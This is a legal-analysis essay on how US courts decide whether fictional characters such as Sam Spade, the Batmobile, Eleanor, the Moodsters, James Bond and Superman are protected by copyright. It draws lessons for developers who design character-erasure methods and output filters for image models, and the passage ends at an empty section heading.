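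In the 2025 draft article *It's a Prop!*, Duan and Bamberger read Hand as doubting that a likeness between characters could be enough by itself. Hand did write that he knew of no such case. His rule makes protection a matter of degree, but it gives little guidance on a character whose owners have developed it in several incompatible ways.

### The character as the story being told

The Ninth Circuit set a much harder test in 1954, in a case about Sam Spade, the detective in Dashiell Hammett's novel *The Maltese Falcon*. In 1930, Hammett and his publisher sold Warner Bros. the novel's film, radio and television rights for $8,500. Hammett later licensed Spade for other stories, and a weekly radio series, *Adventures of Sam Spade*, ran from 1946 to 1950. Warner sued, claiming that it had bought exclusive use of the characters along with the rights to the novel.

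Stephens (1954), in *Warner Bros. Pictures v. Columbia Broadcasting System*, first rejected the claim on the contract, which listed many rights, including the title, but not characters. Detective writers since Poe had carried their heroes from one story to the next, and $8,500 seemed too little for giving up that right. On copyright, Stephens wrote that a character might qualify for protection if it "really constitutes the story being told", but not if it is "only the chessman in the game of telling the story". Spade did not qualify because the story was about the search for the falcon.

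Taken literally, this test excludes almost every character. *The Moodsters Company v. The Walt Disney Company*, a brief that a law student and three professors (Izgi, Ravid and colleagues) submitted to the Supreme Court in 2020, quotes a treatise's comment that the test seems to envisage a story without a plot. Stephens wanted to keep Hammett free to write about his own detective, but if copyright does not cover Spade at all, anyone else may write about him too.

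The Ninth Circuit later called the passage either a side remark or an alternative ground for the decision, and in 1978 it declined to apply the test to comic-book characters. But it never overruled the test. In 2020, in the Moodsters dispute (covered in a later section), the court confirmed that a character may still qualify for protection under the test.

A developer could do little with this test, because whether Spade is the story or only a piece in it depends on the plot, and a single picture has none. The test also doesn't identify any attributes. In his summary of the novel, Stephens described Spade as "a clever, laconic, rangy-looking man" of doubtful morals. Only "rangy-looking" describes his appearance, and it fits many detectives.

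### Replicas from Gotham Garage

Mark Towle's business, Gotham Garage, built copies of cars from films and television, including the Batmobiles from the 1966 television series *Batman* and the 1989 film. He sold these Batmobile copies to collectors for about $90,000 each. DC Comics sued him in 2011 and won in the district court in 2013.

Towle had a plausible defence because neither car matched any particular drawing in DC's comics, and DC did not own the copyright in the series or the film. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Towle's later request for a Supreme Court hearing, McPherson, Rane and Zerner explain that the designer George Barris built the 1966 car in 15 days from a one-of-a-kind Lincoln. Anton Furst designed the 1989 car for Warner Bros. To win, DC had to show that both cars contained something from the comics even though the designs differed.

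Judge Ikuta, writing for a three-judge panel in *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), held that the Batmobile was a character. The Supreme Court declined to take the case.

### The three parts and the evidence for each

Ikuta drew the test from earlier decisions. It applies to characters in comic books, television programmes and films:

1. The character must generally have "physical as well as conceptual qualities".
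2. It must be "sufficiently delineated" for people to recognise it as the same character whenever it appears. Across different productions it must display "consistent, identifiable character traits and attributes", although its appearance may vary.
3. It must be "especially distinctive" and "contain some unique elements of expression". A stock character, such as a magician in standard magician's dress, fails.

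The character need not speak or have a mind, so a car can qualify.

The first part of the test comes from the 1978 decision, which concerned underground comics that showed Disney characters as promiscuous drug-takers. That court contrasted drawn characters with purely literary ones. The court in the Batmobile case found in one sentence that the Batmobile met this part, because it had appeared in drawings and as a real car on screen. Almost any drawn character would meet it as easily. Duan and Bamberger complain that courts require "conceptual qualities" but rarely examine them.

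Most of the evidence concerned the second part of the test. Ikuta found that the car was "almost always" bat-like, with a bat-themed front, wings extending from the top or back, exaggerated fenders, a curved windscreen and bat emblems. She also found that it behaved consistently as a fast, powerful, crime-fighting car. In one comic it "tears up the street like a cyclone". The television car makes emergency turns with reverse rockets, and the film car can shed its outer body to fit through narrow gaps.

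The third kind of evidence was the car's equipment, since it "always contains the most up-to-date weaponry and technology". For the comics, Ikuta listed a hotline to the police commissioner, an alarm and a mobile crime laboratory. For the television series, she listed a warning bell, a phone, a viewing screen and a "Bat-ray", and for the film, machine guns, bombs, "shinbreakers" and disc launchers. No item appears on all three lists. Having the latest equipment is the trait that persists, and it is several steps along Hand's series of abstractions.

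Ikuta spent only three sentences on the third part of the test. She cited the car's status as Batman's loyal, bat-themed sidekick, the traits she had already described, and its "unique and highly recognizable name". She concluded that the car was not merely a stock character. She did not compare it with other armed or gadget-filled cars in fiction.

### Why the changes in appearance did not matter

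Towle pointed out that the Batmobile appeared in a 1988 comic as an armoured tank with large tyres and a rocket launcher, and that the 1989 car could turn into a "Batmissile". Ikuta answered that consistent traits matter more than a consistent appearance. She compared the changes to James Bond swapping swimming trunks for a tuxedo. She also relied on a 1998 decision about Godzilla, who looked different from film to film but was always a gigantic, fire-breathing, prehistoric dinosaur in the modern world. She counted the tank and the missile in DC's favour because they showed that the car could adapt to whatever Batman needed.

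A weakness of that last argument is that it is hard to refute. If adaptability is one of the traits, every departure from the usual design confirms it. The comparison with Bond is also imperfect, because Bond is the same man in swimming trunks or a tuxedo, whereas nothing physical carries over from a converted Lincoln to a tank.

The decision left open how closely someone else's car may resemble the Batmobile. Towle admitted copying the two screen cars, so Ikuta skipped the usual comparison for substantial similarity. She held that DC still owned whatever the series and the film had taken from its comics, and that anyone who copied the screen cars copied that material too. Her remarks about costume changes concerned versions that DC had drawn or licensed, so they do not imply that every armoured black car generated by an image model is the Batmobile.

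The traits that earned protection also differ from the features that Towle copied. McPherson and colleagues argued that his replicas were not "swift", "cunning" or "elusive", and that only a script could make them so. Similarly, a still picture can show bat wings and emblems but not a habit of fighting crime. Towle nevertheless lost, because he had reproduced two particular designs. A boundary specification for a character like this therefore needs both a description of the traits that unite its versions and reference pictures of each version. An output filter would have to rely mostly on the pictures.

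### What the name did

The district judge had noted that the car goes by "one consistent name", and Ikuta counted the name towards the car's distinctiveness. McPherson and colleagues objected that trademark law, not copyright, protects the name, citing US Copyright Office guidance that registering a drawing of a character does not cover the character's name. They are right that copyright does not protect the name, but a court can still treat it as evidence that audiences see a single character.

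The name may have mattered more in deciding which cars to compare. In *Detective Comics* no. 48, the Batmobile is a red convertible with no fins or bat motif. Without the shared name and driver, nobody would group it with the later cars. McPherson and colleagues warned that the court's reasoning would make even a skateboard DC's property if someone called it a Batmobile.

Dropping the name would not have protected Towle. According to his lawyers, the injunction against him covers every version of the car, whatever he calls it. A character's name is useful to a developer mainly for gathering examples of the character.

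A 1965 contract between Barris and the producers of the television series also identified the Batmobile more precisely than a name could. The district judge quoted it in the opinion that McPherson and colleagues attached to their petition. The contract referred to required "Batmobile features", which one of its articles and a set of attached drawings laid out, and it left the rights of DC's predecessor in those features intact. This is hard to reconcile with the petition's statement that Barris designed the car without looking at any drawings, although the attached ones may have been his own. The contract comes close to a specification of the character's boundary. Other owners probably have similar documents for their licensees, and a developer negotiating with an owner could ask for them.

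### The test as a procedure

A developer could turn Ikuta's reasoning into four steps, each of which needs some judgment.

1. Collect the character's appearances. Someone has to judge which ones count, whether a shared name is enough to include a version, and how much weight a one-off design deserves.

2. Find the traits that persist. Checking whether a given picture has bat wings is fairly easy. The judgment lies in how generally to word each trait and how many exceptions to allow. Ikuta allowed some, since the car was only "almost always" bat-like.

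3. Discard the stock traits. Whether a trait is standard depends on the genre and period that someone chooses for comparison. McPherson and colleagues observe, for instance, that many ordinary cars have fins and curved windscreens.

4. Ask whether what is left is distinctive. The test sets no threshold for this, and the person deciding will usually know the character already, which makes it hard to judge the remaining traits on their own.

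At the third step, Ikuta asked whether the character as a whole was a stock one, rather than judging each trait separately. Judging traits separately suits a filter better because reviewers can check each decision, but it can remove too much. A red cap and blue overalls are both ordinary clothes, and a reviewer who crossed them off one at a time would never consider the combination that makes people think of Mario. Reviewers should therefore reconsider combinations of the discarded traits at the fourth step.

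### Fame and the choice of description

Izgi and colleagues argue that the character tests have come to favour widely distributed characters whose owners have vast resources, and that every test demands more than the Supreme Court requires for copyright. In 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, the Court held that a work needs only independent creation and a minimal amount of creativity. The second part of the Towle test seems to favour famous characters, because DC could present decades of comics, a television series and a film, whereas an artist who has published one story has no record of persistence.

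The test doesn't formally require fame. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit wrote of "consistent, widely identifiable traits", and Ikuta left out "widely" when she set out the test's three parts. But she then relied on the Batmobile's "highly recognizable" name, so public recognition still helped DC. This bias toward famous characters matters to a developer mainly when a character is obscure. A little-known artist's character might fail the test, and a filter that followed the test alone would then let near-copies of the artist's drawings through.

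McPherson and colleagues raise the deeper problem that a court can choose how generally to describe a character. They argued that the Ninth Circuit had protected a mere idea, since DC had drawn over 100 Batmobiles that shared little beyond the name and the driver. Their petition describes eight of these. The table sorts possible descriptions from most specific to most general and shows how many of the eight cars fit each.

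| Description | Cars that fit |
|---|---|
| One large fin at the rear | 3 of 8 |
| One or more fins at the rear | 5 of 8 |
| Any bat-themed feature, such as a face, bat fins or a logo | 6 of 8 |
| A vehicle that Batman drives and the comics call the Batmobile | 8 of 8 |

The more general descriptions fit more of the cars but give less detail about how any of them looks. The second and third parts of the test are therefore hard to satisfy together, because a trait specific enough to count as expression rather than an idea is usually missing from some version. A court that already wants to protect the character can look for a description with an intermediate level of detail to satisfy both.

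Duan and Bamberger regard the tests as "fuzzy" and point out that courts have never properly defined a character. They would limit this kind of protection to figures with agency and personality, which would probably exclude the Batmobile as a prop. That would settle which things qualify, but not how to describe them. The two engineers could still disagree about whether a description of Mario, who would qualify, should include his cap.

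The best reply is that whether a trait persists is a question of fact. McPherson and colleagues picked their eight cars to show how much the design varied, yet six of them still look bat-like in some way. No court could truthfully find that the Batmobile always has a single fin or is always black, even if that finding would help DC. The test can also exclude a character entirely. In 2025, according to the legal news site IP Update, the Ninth Circuit held that Eleanor, a car from the *Gone in 60 Seconds* films, failed every part of the test.

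This reply is correct, but the record of past appearances only rules out descriptions that it contradicts, and more than one can remain. "Batman's bat-themed crime-fighting car" fits most of the versions, and so does "a hero's armed, high-tech car", which would also cover many vehicles unrelated to Batman. The third part of the test ought to exclude the broader wording, but Ikuta gives it three sentences and doesn't explain how. A developer could measure how much the wording matters by asking several people to describe a character from the same set of appearances and comparing which images each description would block.

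## Eleanor the Mustang and the Moodsters: characters that failed the test

Judge Ikuta found a description of the Batmobile that fitted most of its versions and still set it apart from other cars. The Ninth Circuit looked for such a description in two later cases and found none. One case concerned five cartoon emotions called the Moodsters, and the other a series of Ford Mustangs called Eleanor. The parties in the Mustang case had also signed a contract barring one of them from copying two specific parts of the car, so the case allows a comparison between a list of parts and a concept.

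### Eleven Mustangs

In the 1974 film *Gone in 60 Seconds*, thieves have to steal 48 types of car and use a woman's name as the code for each, with "Eleanor" for a Ford Mustang. Three more films use the name. In *Carroll Shelby Licensing, Inc. v. Halicki*, Kernodle (2025), writing for a three-judge panel, counted eleven versions of the car. The table reaches the same total by counting the reused footage again. The table's details come from the 2022 order of Judge Mark Scarsi, who watched all four films before ruling. Coates, Wax and colleagues (2025) attached that order to the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* in which they asked the Supreme Court to review Kernodle's decision.

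| Film | What "Eleanor" refers to | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| *Gone in 60 Seconds* (1974) | Code name for a yellow and black 1973 Mustang | 4, one of them battered in a 40-minute chase |
| *The Junkman* (1982) | The battered car as a film prop, with slogans painted on its side | 1 |
| *Deadline Auto Theft* (1983) | As in the first film, mostly in the same footage | 4 |
| *Gone in 60 Seconds* (2000 remake) | Code name for a 1967 Shelby GT500 Mustang | 2: one sleek and grey with black stripes, one rusty and without paint |

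After the remake, the company of the racing driver and car designer Carroll Shelby licensed a workshop to build the GT500E, a copy of the grey car. Denice Halicki, the widow of the first film's director, owns the merchandising rights to Eleanor, and she sued. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit said that Eleanor seemed to qualify for protection but left the question to the trial court, and the parties settled in 2009. Shelby's company then licensed another workshop, Classic Recreations, to build the GT500CR. Classic Recreations had held a licence from Halicki's side to build Eleanor replicas until a few weeks earlier. The grey car has twelve features that distinguish it from other Mustangs of its type, and according to Coates and colleagues nobody disputes that the GT500CR has ten of them.

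### How the car failed each part

Scarsi thought Eleanor "readily met" the first part of the Towle test, which requires "physical as well as conceptual qualities", and the parties agreed. Kernodle gave the word "conceptual" more weight than earlier courts had. He said conceptual qualities include human-like qualities, agency and volition, sentience and emotion, personality, speech, thought, and interaction with other characters or objects. He found none of these in Eleanor, because the films' heroes always do the driving, and concluded that the car was "more akin to a prop than a character". He also cited a brief from 20 professors. Their counsel, Charles Duan, co-wrote *It's a Prop!*.

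Halicki cited the end of the remake, where the rusty car's engine dies, as if from jealousy, when the hero's girlfriend gets in. Kernodle dismissed this as speculation about a car in obvious need of repair. Coates and colleagues object that he ignored an earlier scene, in which the grey car stalls after the hero knocks off its mirror and starts again only when he pleads with it. They also argue that he contradicted the Batmobile decision, which protected a car without "sentient attributes". Kernodle reasoned that sentience is only one quality on the list, and that the Batmobile had shown personality and some autonomy.

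His evidence for that was weak. Ikuta had called the car loyal and quoted a comic that compared it to an impatient steed, but these are figures of speech about a car that Batman drives. The claim that it can drive itself came from the professors' brief. A hero begging his engine to start seems to be much the same kind of evidence as Ikuta's.

Eleanor's failure on the second part of the test, which requires consistent traits, is easier to accept. The car is yellow, then grey, then rusty and unpainted, and Kernodle noted that viewers can't recognise the later versions until somebody introduces them. Halicki proposed other traits, such as being hard to steal and always suffering severe damage. But the thieves steal most of the Eleanors easily, and fewer than half appear damaged. Kernodle credited the skilful escapes and spectacular jumps to the drivers. In Scarsi's view, the only consistent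 traits were that each car was a Ford Mustang and was named Eleanor.

Scarsi also found that some of the traits in earlier court opinions were not in the films. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit had written that thefts of the other cars go largely as planned, while any attempt to steal Eleanor becomes complicated. Ikuta repeated the point in the Batmobile case. Scarsi traced it to exaggerations in Halicki's briefs. In the films, other thefts become complicated too, as thieves find a live tiger in the back seat of one car, heroin in another and a snake in a third. Shelby's lawyers also made a mistake, counting five Eleanors in the first film instead of four. A developer who takes a character's description from its owner, or from a language model, should therefore check it against the works.

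On distinctiveness, the third part of the test, Kernodle found that nothing separated Eleanor from "any number of sports cars" in action films. Unlike the Batmobile's name, Eleanor's did not help, because the thieves chose it for being ordinary enough not to arouse suspicion. The name also refers to a type of car, since any Mustang of the right model will fill the order. Scarsi accepted the name as a consistent trait but gave it no weight as a distinctive one.

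### Which versions count

Halicki argued as a fallback that the remake's car deserved protection by itself. Kernodle rejected this in a footnote because Halicki had cited no case in which a court protected a character based on only some of its appearances, and the Ninth Circuit's precedents suggested that all of them count. He added that the remake's car would fail the first part of the test anyway.

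This choice matters a great deal. If $A_i$ is the set of attributes that version $i$ displays, then a strict reading of the second part keeps only

$$A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n,$$

the attributes that all $n$ versions share. Each new version can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and the third part then asks whether whatever is left is distinctive. The grey car has twelve unusual features, a nitrous oxide switch and a hero who talks to it. Pooled with ten other cars, it contributes a make and a name.

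Ikuta had allowed exceptions for the Batmobile, but a similar allowance would probably not have qualified Eleanor for protection. The description "usually a Mustang with black stripes" fits many versions of Eleanor, but it also fits many Mustangs that have nothing to do with the films.

Scarsi applied the test but had doubts about it. He noted that it seems to require several works, because consistency can't be measured in a character who has appeared only once. He also wondered whether an owner could lose or alter an existing copyright by publishing a new version that departs from the old ones, for example by casting a woman as James Bond.

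Erasure methods that target a name similarly pool different versions of a character. "Eleanor" refers to a yellow car, a grey one and a rusty one, and an average of the three would match none of them. Separate reference pictures for each version, as for the Batmobile, would avoid this, even though the Ninth Circuit refused to judge a version separately.

### Colour plus emotion

The Moodsters show the same problem with characters who plainly have personalities. Denise Daniels, an expert on children's emotional development, created them in 2005. Business Law Today's *InsideOut* describes them as five figures, each with a colour and an emotion: pink for love, yellow for happiness, blue for sadness, red for anger and green for fear. A television pilot followed in 2007, and toys and books in 2015. Daniels said she had pitched the idea to Disney and its subsidiary Pixar between 2005 and 2009.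 She sued over Pixar's film *Inside Out* (2015), which also has colour-coded characters named for emotions.

According to IP & Media Law Updates' *The Batmobile is Copyrightable... Your Cute and Fuzzy Characters May Not Be*, very little about the Moodsters stayed the same over the years except their colours and emotions. The early Moodsters looked like insects, with skinny bodies, long ears and tall antennas that glowed when they felt something strongly. The later ones were small, round bears in detective's hats and capes.

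Loeb & Loeb's *Daniels v. The Walt Disney Co* (2018) reports that the district court dismissed the claim in January 2018, let Daniels rewrite it, and then dismissed it again. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2020. The Moodsters passed the first part of the test because they existed as drawings. They failed the second because so much about them had changed. For the third, the court considered only what had stayed constant, a colour and an emotion. It held that copyright does not cover using colours to represent emotions, a point that the legal blog post *9th Circuit Re-Addresses Copyrightability of Graphically-Depicted Characters in Lawsuit Against Disney* (2020) puts in its headline. Turning an emotion into a person is not enough for protection either.

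Daniels also argued that the Moodsters qualified for protection under the older test from the Sam Spade case. Justia's *Daniels v. The Walt Disney Co., No. 18-55635 (9th Cir. 2020)* (2020) reports that the court rejected this argument because the characters were only a means of telling the story, and that the five as a group had no better claim to protection than they did individually.

The ruling on colour and emotion, at least, seems right, because red has long stood for anger. A developer who erased "colour-coded emotions" to protect Daniels would also block *Inside Out*, along with any picture of a furious red cartoon face. But the antennas that glow with feeling are much more specific, and the court disregarded them only because Daniels later redrew the characters as bears. Coates and colleagues complain that the consistency requirement makes an author's different ways of being original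 "cancel each other out".

### A hood and two headlights

The fourth section of the 2009 settlement between Halicki and Shelby instead barred Shelby from using, making, licensing or copying two features of the remake's car: the "exaggerated, raised hump" of the hood and a pair of small inset headlights, which the contract specified as a three-inch moulded hole with a two-inch light. Attached photographs showed both features. The section exempted products manufactured by Ford.

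The GT500CR has neither feature, and these are presumably the two of the grey car's twelve that it lacks. If so, its builders came as close to Eleanor as the list allowed.

Halicki argued that the contract barred copying more than the hood and lights it listed. Under a later section, Shelby "shall not manufacture or sell any Eleanors", and an attached photograph labelled eleven features of the car. Kernodle held that the contract barred copying only the hood and the lights. He reasoned that the list would have had no purpose if the later section prohibited copying every feature. He also noted that the contract used "Eleanor" in several senses, including a character, a trademark and an idea embodied in photographs. He read "Eleanors" in the later section as cars with the listed hood or lights.

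The contract also transferred the copyright in the Eleanor character to Halicki and barred Shelby from using it. That clause turned out to cover nothing, as Scarsi remarked in his 2023 verdict on the contract claims, because Shelby could not have used or licensed intellectual property "that does not exist". The two listed parts were still off limits, because a contract can restrict things that copyright does not protect.

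The table compares the list with the concept Halicki wanted, which was roughly anything that looks like the remake's Eleanor.

| Car | List: this hood or these lights | Concept: looks like the remake's Eleanor |
|---|---|---|
| GT500E, with all the features | Covered | Covered |
| GT500CR, with ten of twelve features | Not covered | Covered, in Halicki's view |
| A different model with the same hood | Covered | Probably not covered |
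| A Ford-built car with the hood and lights | Exempt | Probably covered |
| An ordinary Shelby GT500 | Not covered | Not covered |

Anyone with a ruler can apply the list, and two people will nearly always agree on the result. An output filter could probably learn to detect both listed parts, although it couldn't tell from a picture whether Ford had made the car. But anyone can get around the list by leaving out those parts and keeping the rest. The concept covers the GT500CR, but somebody has to decide how much resemblance is enough, and the two sides litigated that question for years.

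One could combine the two by listing all twelve features and blocking any car that has, say, eight of them. This would block the GT500CR and allow the ordinary GT500, which has none. But a small badge would still count as much as the whole shape of the hood unless someone assigned weights, and neither the contract nor the Towle test provides any.

### The petition and the other circuits

In October 2025, Halicki asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Coates and colleagues argued that the outcome depended on where she had sued. The Second, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, federal appeals courts that cover New York, Chicago and Florida among other places, ask only whether a character is distinct from a stock character. This rule goes back to Learned Hand's remarks on Sir Toby Belch. The Eighth Circuit's position is unclear because it has relied on decisions from both sides of the split.

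The clearest example is a 2004 opinion by Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit. He wrote that nobody could own "an unexpectedly knowledgeable old wino", but that a specific name and appearance would change the result. The comic-book character at issue had the obviously false title of Count, an age, a name, certain things he knew and said, and a face faintly like that of Moses. "No more is required for a character copyright," Posner concluded. He did not require a record of consistent appearances, and the character had to be "distinctive" but not "especially distinctive".

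Shelby's side waived its right to respond to the petition, in a form on file at the U.S. Supreme Court (2025), and the Court declined the case on 10 November 2025, as IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Denies Petition Seeking Review of Ninth Circuit’s ‘Gone in 60 Seconds’* (2025) reported. The denial leaves the Ninth Circuit's decision in force but doesn't endorse its reasoning, and the circuits still disagree. A developer whose model is available throughout the United States therefore can't assume that a character that fails the Ninth Circuit's test is free to use in other circuits.

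### Is the test too narrow?

Coates and colleagues object, as Izgi and colleagues had in the Moodsters case, that the test demands more than copyright normally requires. They also warn that Kernodle's list would exclude even *Star Wars*' Death Star and Millennium Falcon, and that the consistency requirement favours flat characters who never change.

Other commentators welcome the limits on character copyright. Techdirt's *Calling All Cars Named Eleanor!* raises the concern that a copyright in a character lets its owner stop others from using characters with "some of the same rough contours". Frankfurt Kurnit's *Eleanor the Ford Mustang from Gone in 60 Seconds*, a law firm's commentary, calls Halicki's claim a stretch. It lists Herbie the sentient Volkswagen, Lightning McQueen from *Cars*, and the murderous Plymouth in *Christine* as fictional cars that would still qualify for protection.

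The *Star Wars* warning is overstated, because losing protection as a character doesn't put a design in the public domain. The copyright in the film remains, and Scarsi treated the two as separate questions. The complaint about consistency is stronger. The purpose of copyright doesn't explain why an artist who draws two original versions of a character should get less protection than an artist who draws one.

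A more lenient test would not necessarily change who wins. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit considered other courts' looser approach in a dispute over the television series *The A-Team*, and the plaintiff's characters failed that too. The early Moodsters would probably pass Posner's test, but Daniels would then have to show that Disney copied what made them distinctive, and the emotions in *Inside Out* are neither insects with glowing antennas nor bears in capes. Halicki would have a better chance. If the remake's car qualified for protection by itself, the court would have to decide whether ten of its twelve features amount to substantial similarity.

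## James Bond and the Honda advertisement: a character copied without its name

In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer v. American Honda Motor Co* (1995), the US District Court for the Central District of California made a comparison of this kind for a television advertisement that never mentions James Bond and features none of the actors who played him. MGM and Danjaq, which owned sixteen Bond films, had sued Honda over the advertisement. Judge Kenyon found that it probably infringed both the films and the character, and ordered Honda to stop showing it. This was a preliminary injunction, which comes before any trial, so he had to decide only who was likely to win.

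### "James Bob"

The advertisement, "Escape", first aired in October 1994 and promoted the Honda del Sol, a car with a detachable roof. A well-dressed young couple are escaping an earlier danger in the car when a high-tech helicopter begins chasing them. A grotesque villain with metal-encased arms jumps onto the car. The driver turns flirtatiously to his companion and releases the roof, and the villain flies off with it.

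Gary Yoshida, a vice-president of Honda's advertising agency, said he got the idea for the advertisement from the end of the film *Aliens* and had never watched more than a few minutes of any Bond film. Other evidence weakened his account. One of the project's working titles was "James Bob", which Yoshida and Honda's advertising manager both understood as a pun. The agency said it had dropped that concept in 1992 and whited out "James" on the storyboards. But in 1994 the casting director asked talent agencies for "James Bond"-type actors, and Yoshida kept calling the hero "James" when lawyers questioned him.

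For Kenyon, this evidence helped to show access and made independent creation hard to believe.

After MGM complained, Honda changed the couple's accents from British to American and made the music less like the horns of the Bond theme. This version ran during the Super Bowl. Kenyon thought the average viewer would still "immediately think of James Bond".

### Bond's traits and Honda's reply

MGM described Bond as cold-blooded, overtly sexual, strong, sophisticated and a good shot, with a licence to kill and a taste for martinis "shaken, not stirred". Honda replied that Bond had changed enormously from film to film and actor to actor. Judge Kenyon reasoned instead that if several actors can play Bond, his specific qualities must stay constant. He held that Bond would probably qualify for protection even under the severe test from the Sam Spade case, because audiences go to these films for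 the hero rather than the story.

As with the Batmobile, the traits that made the character protectable differ from the ones the defendant copied. The court does not mention a martini, gun or licence to kill in the advertisement. The Honda driver mainly shows two traits from MGM's list, sophistication and sex appeal.

Honda mainly argued that MGM wanted a monopoly over the "action/spy/police hero" genre. Its expert Hal Needham, who directed the *Smokey and the Bandit* comedies, suggested that the Bond films had copied three British television series of the 1960s, including *The Avengers*. MGM answered with Brian Clemens, who had worked on all three series and said that the advertisement resembled Bond but none of them. That doesn't really answer Needham, because an advertisement can copy Bond closely and still take only what Bond had borrowed.

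The film historian Drew Casper gave a better answer. He said that the Bond films had mixed the spy thriller with adventure, comedy and fantasy, and that this produced a kind of hero, villain, mission and music that earlier spy thrillers didn't have. Kenyon accepted this, writing that a filmmaker could stage a helicopter chase in countless ways, but only the Bond films brought these elements together.

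### Comparing the two works

Kenyon applied the Ninth Circuit's two-part test. For the extrinsic part, he compared the works element by element with the help of the experts. The last column of the table, which is not from the opinion, shows how much of each likeness could appear in a single generated picture.

| Element | What Kenyon found in both works | In a still picture |
|---|---|---|
| Theme, plot and sequence | A handsome hero and a beautiful woman flee a grotesque villain and escape through intelligence and gadgets | One moment of it |
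| Setting | A high-speed chase with the villain close behind | Most of it |
| Mood and pace | Fast action, high-tech effects and loud horn music | Little |
| Dialogue | Dry wit and subtle humour | None |
| Characters | Young, British-looking men in tuxedos, calm under pressure, who attract their companions and are attracted to them | Looks and clothes |

He then listed six details that Honda appeared to have lifted from particular films. In *The Spy Who Loved Me*, a helicopter attacks Bond's white sports car on a deserted road, and the henchman Jaws attacks a vehicle as Bond tries to escape in it. The villain in *Dr. No* has metal hands. Bond's car in *Goldfinger* has a roof that detaches at the flick of a lever. In *Moonraker*, Jaws jumps out of an aeroplane wearing oversized goggles and baring his metal teeth, and Honda's villain has similar goggles and teeth when he leaves his helicopter.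 In *You Only Live Twice*, a helicopter picks up a speeding car with a magnet, while Honda's helicopter lowers the villain on a cable.

The six details are better evidence than the table. In 1995, courts applying the extrinsic test looked for similarity of "general ideas", and Kenyon referred openly to "the idea of" a hero or a chase in his findings on plot and setting. Under the current version, set out in the Ninth Circuit's *Biani v. Showtime Networks, Inc* (2025), courts first remove ideas and stock elements. That step might remove most of the table. Kenyon also had to distinguish an earlier Ninth Circuit decision that gave little weight to a fast pace and an ominous mood because any action series has them. He did so on the ground that he could compare these works visually rather than in the abstract.

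Honda objected that it had not taken a substantial part of any one film. The six details do come from five different films, and the villain combines the hands from one with the teeth from another. For Eleanor, the Ninth Circuit had counted only traits that all the versions shared, whereas Kenyon counted anything that appeared in at least one film. The Ninth Circuit was deciding on protection and Kenyon on copying, but his approach makes matches easy to find. If a stock feature has a 10% chance of appearing in any given spy film, and the films are independent, its chance of appearing in at least one of sixteen is

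$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 81\%.$$

One or two matches would therefore be weak evidence of copying, but six in a sixty-second advertisement, including a metal-toothed man in goggles who jumps from an aircraft, are much harder to attribute to chance.

A jury would have decided the intrinsic part at trial, and Kenyon predicted that MGM would win. Honda's lawyer had pointed out that the advertisement's hero was blonder than Bond and its tone more sepia, but Kenyon thought an average viewer would hardly notice.

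### What erasing Bond would have to remove

If a developer erased the words "James Bond" from a model and added an output filter that recognised the Bond actors' faces, the model could still draw every frame of Honda's "Escape". Redirecting "James Bond" to the anchor "secret agent" might not help, since a model's typical secret agent is probably based in large part on Bond. Honda's changes to the accents and music were like a weak erasure because they removed two attributes and left the rest of the combination in place.

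Kenyon didn't specify how much more Honda would have had to remove. In a footnote, he conceded that the film sequences would be mere stock scenes without Bond. But the Honda driver looks like Bond largely because of the scene around him. Without the helicopter and the metal teeth, he would be just a man in a tuxedo. A filter would have to evaluate the figure and the background together, because it could pass both if it examined them separately.

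### Wonderman and Ralph Hinkley

Two Second Circuit cases about Superman show where a shared combination of traits stops being enough to infringe. In *Detective Comics, Inc., v. Bruns Publications, Inc* (1940), Judge Augustus Hand considered a comic-book hero called Wonderman. Like Superman, Wonderman hid a skin-tight costume under ordinary clothes, crushed guns in his hands, ripped open steel doors, shrugged off bullets and fought "evil and injustice". Hand wrote that the only real difference was that Superman wore blue and Wonderman red. Wonderman's publisher argued that heroes of myth and literature already had these attributes. Hand agreed that anyone could use a "benevolent Hercules" but found that the publisher had also copied Superman's pictorial and literary details.

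He also rewrote part of the injunction because its wording was too sweeping. The new text bars the defendants from portraying "any of the feats of strength or powers performed by 'Superman'", or from closely imitating his costume or appearance. Here a court tried to specify the boundary itself, but the wording is still very broad because, taken literally, it covers any hero who stops a bullet.

Forty-three years later, the same court allowed just such a hero. The television network ABC had been refused a licence to make a series about Superboy, so it commissioned *The Greatest American Hero*, about a schoolteacher named Ralph Hinkley who receives a magic suit from a spaceship and loses the instructions. The suit, a tight leotard with a cape and a chest emblem, gives him flight, speed, strength and protection from bullets. He says, "It's a bird . . . it's a plane . . . it's Ralph Hinkley."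 But he screams when he flies, crashes into walls and cowers when people shoot at him. In *Warner Bros. Inc. v. American Broadcasting Co* (1983), Judge Newman wrote that Hinkley follows Superman as Inspector Clouseau follows Sherlock Holmes, and held that no reasonable jury could find Hinkley substantially similar to Superman.

Hinkley has nearly all of Superman's powers, so a count of shared traits would give him a score close to Wonderman's. But Hinkley's timidity and clumsiness contradict Superman's character, while nothing about Wonderman does, and nothing important about the Honda driver contradicts Bond. Newman explained that such differences matter more for a drawn or filmed character than for a plot. Adding new episodes to a copied story doesn't excuse the copying, but viewers perceive a picture as a whole, so a conspicuous difference lessens the likeness. A filter should therefore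 raise its score for traits that match the character and lower it for traits that conflict.

Newman left borderline cases to juries. He gave the example of a figure who has Superman's looks, manner and skills but works for the underworld, and might be either Superman gone astray or a new character. A developer could send similarly ambiguous pictures to a human reviewer.

The owners of Superman had also commissioned a survey, in which 33% of the people who watched the first episode said that Hinkley reminded them of Superman. Newman answered that reminding someone of a character is not the same as being substantially similar to it. Newman's distinction exposes a weakness in the Honda decision. Kenyon stated the intrinsic test as whether an audience could recognise the advertisement as a "picturization" of the Bond films, but he found only that viewers would think of Bond. Judge Wardlaw made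 a related complaint in the tattoo case that the Ninth Circuit is now rehearing. She wrote that the intrinsic test protects the public's "spontaneous" impression instead of the creator's work, Bloomberg Government reported.

Reviewers who check a model's images should therefore be asked more than what a picture reminds them of, but a better question is harder to write. Newman sympathised with the survey's designers, because asking directly about "substantial similarity" would have been leading, and the public doesn't know the term's legal meaning.

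### Can common traits add up to a protected character?

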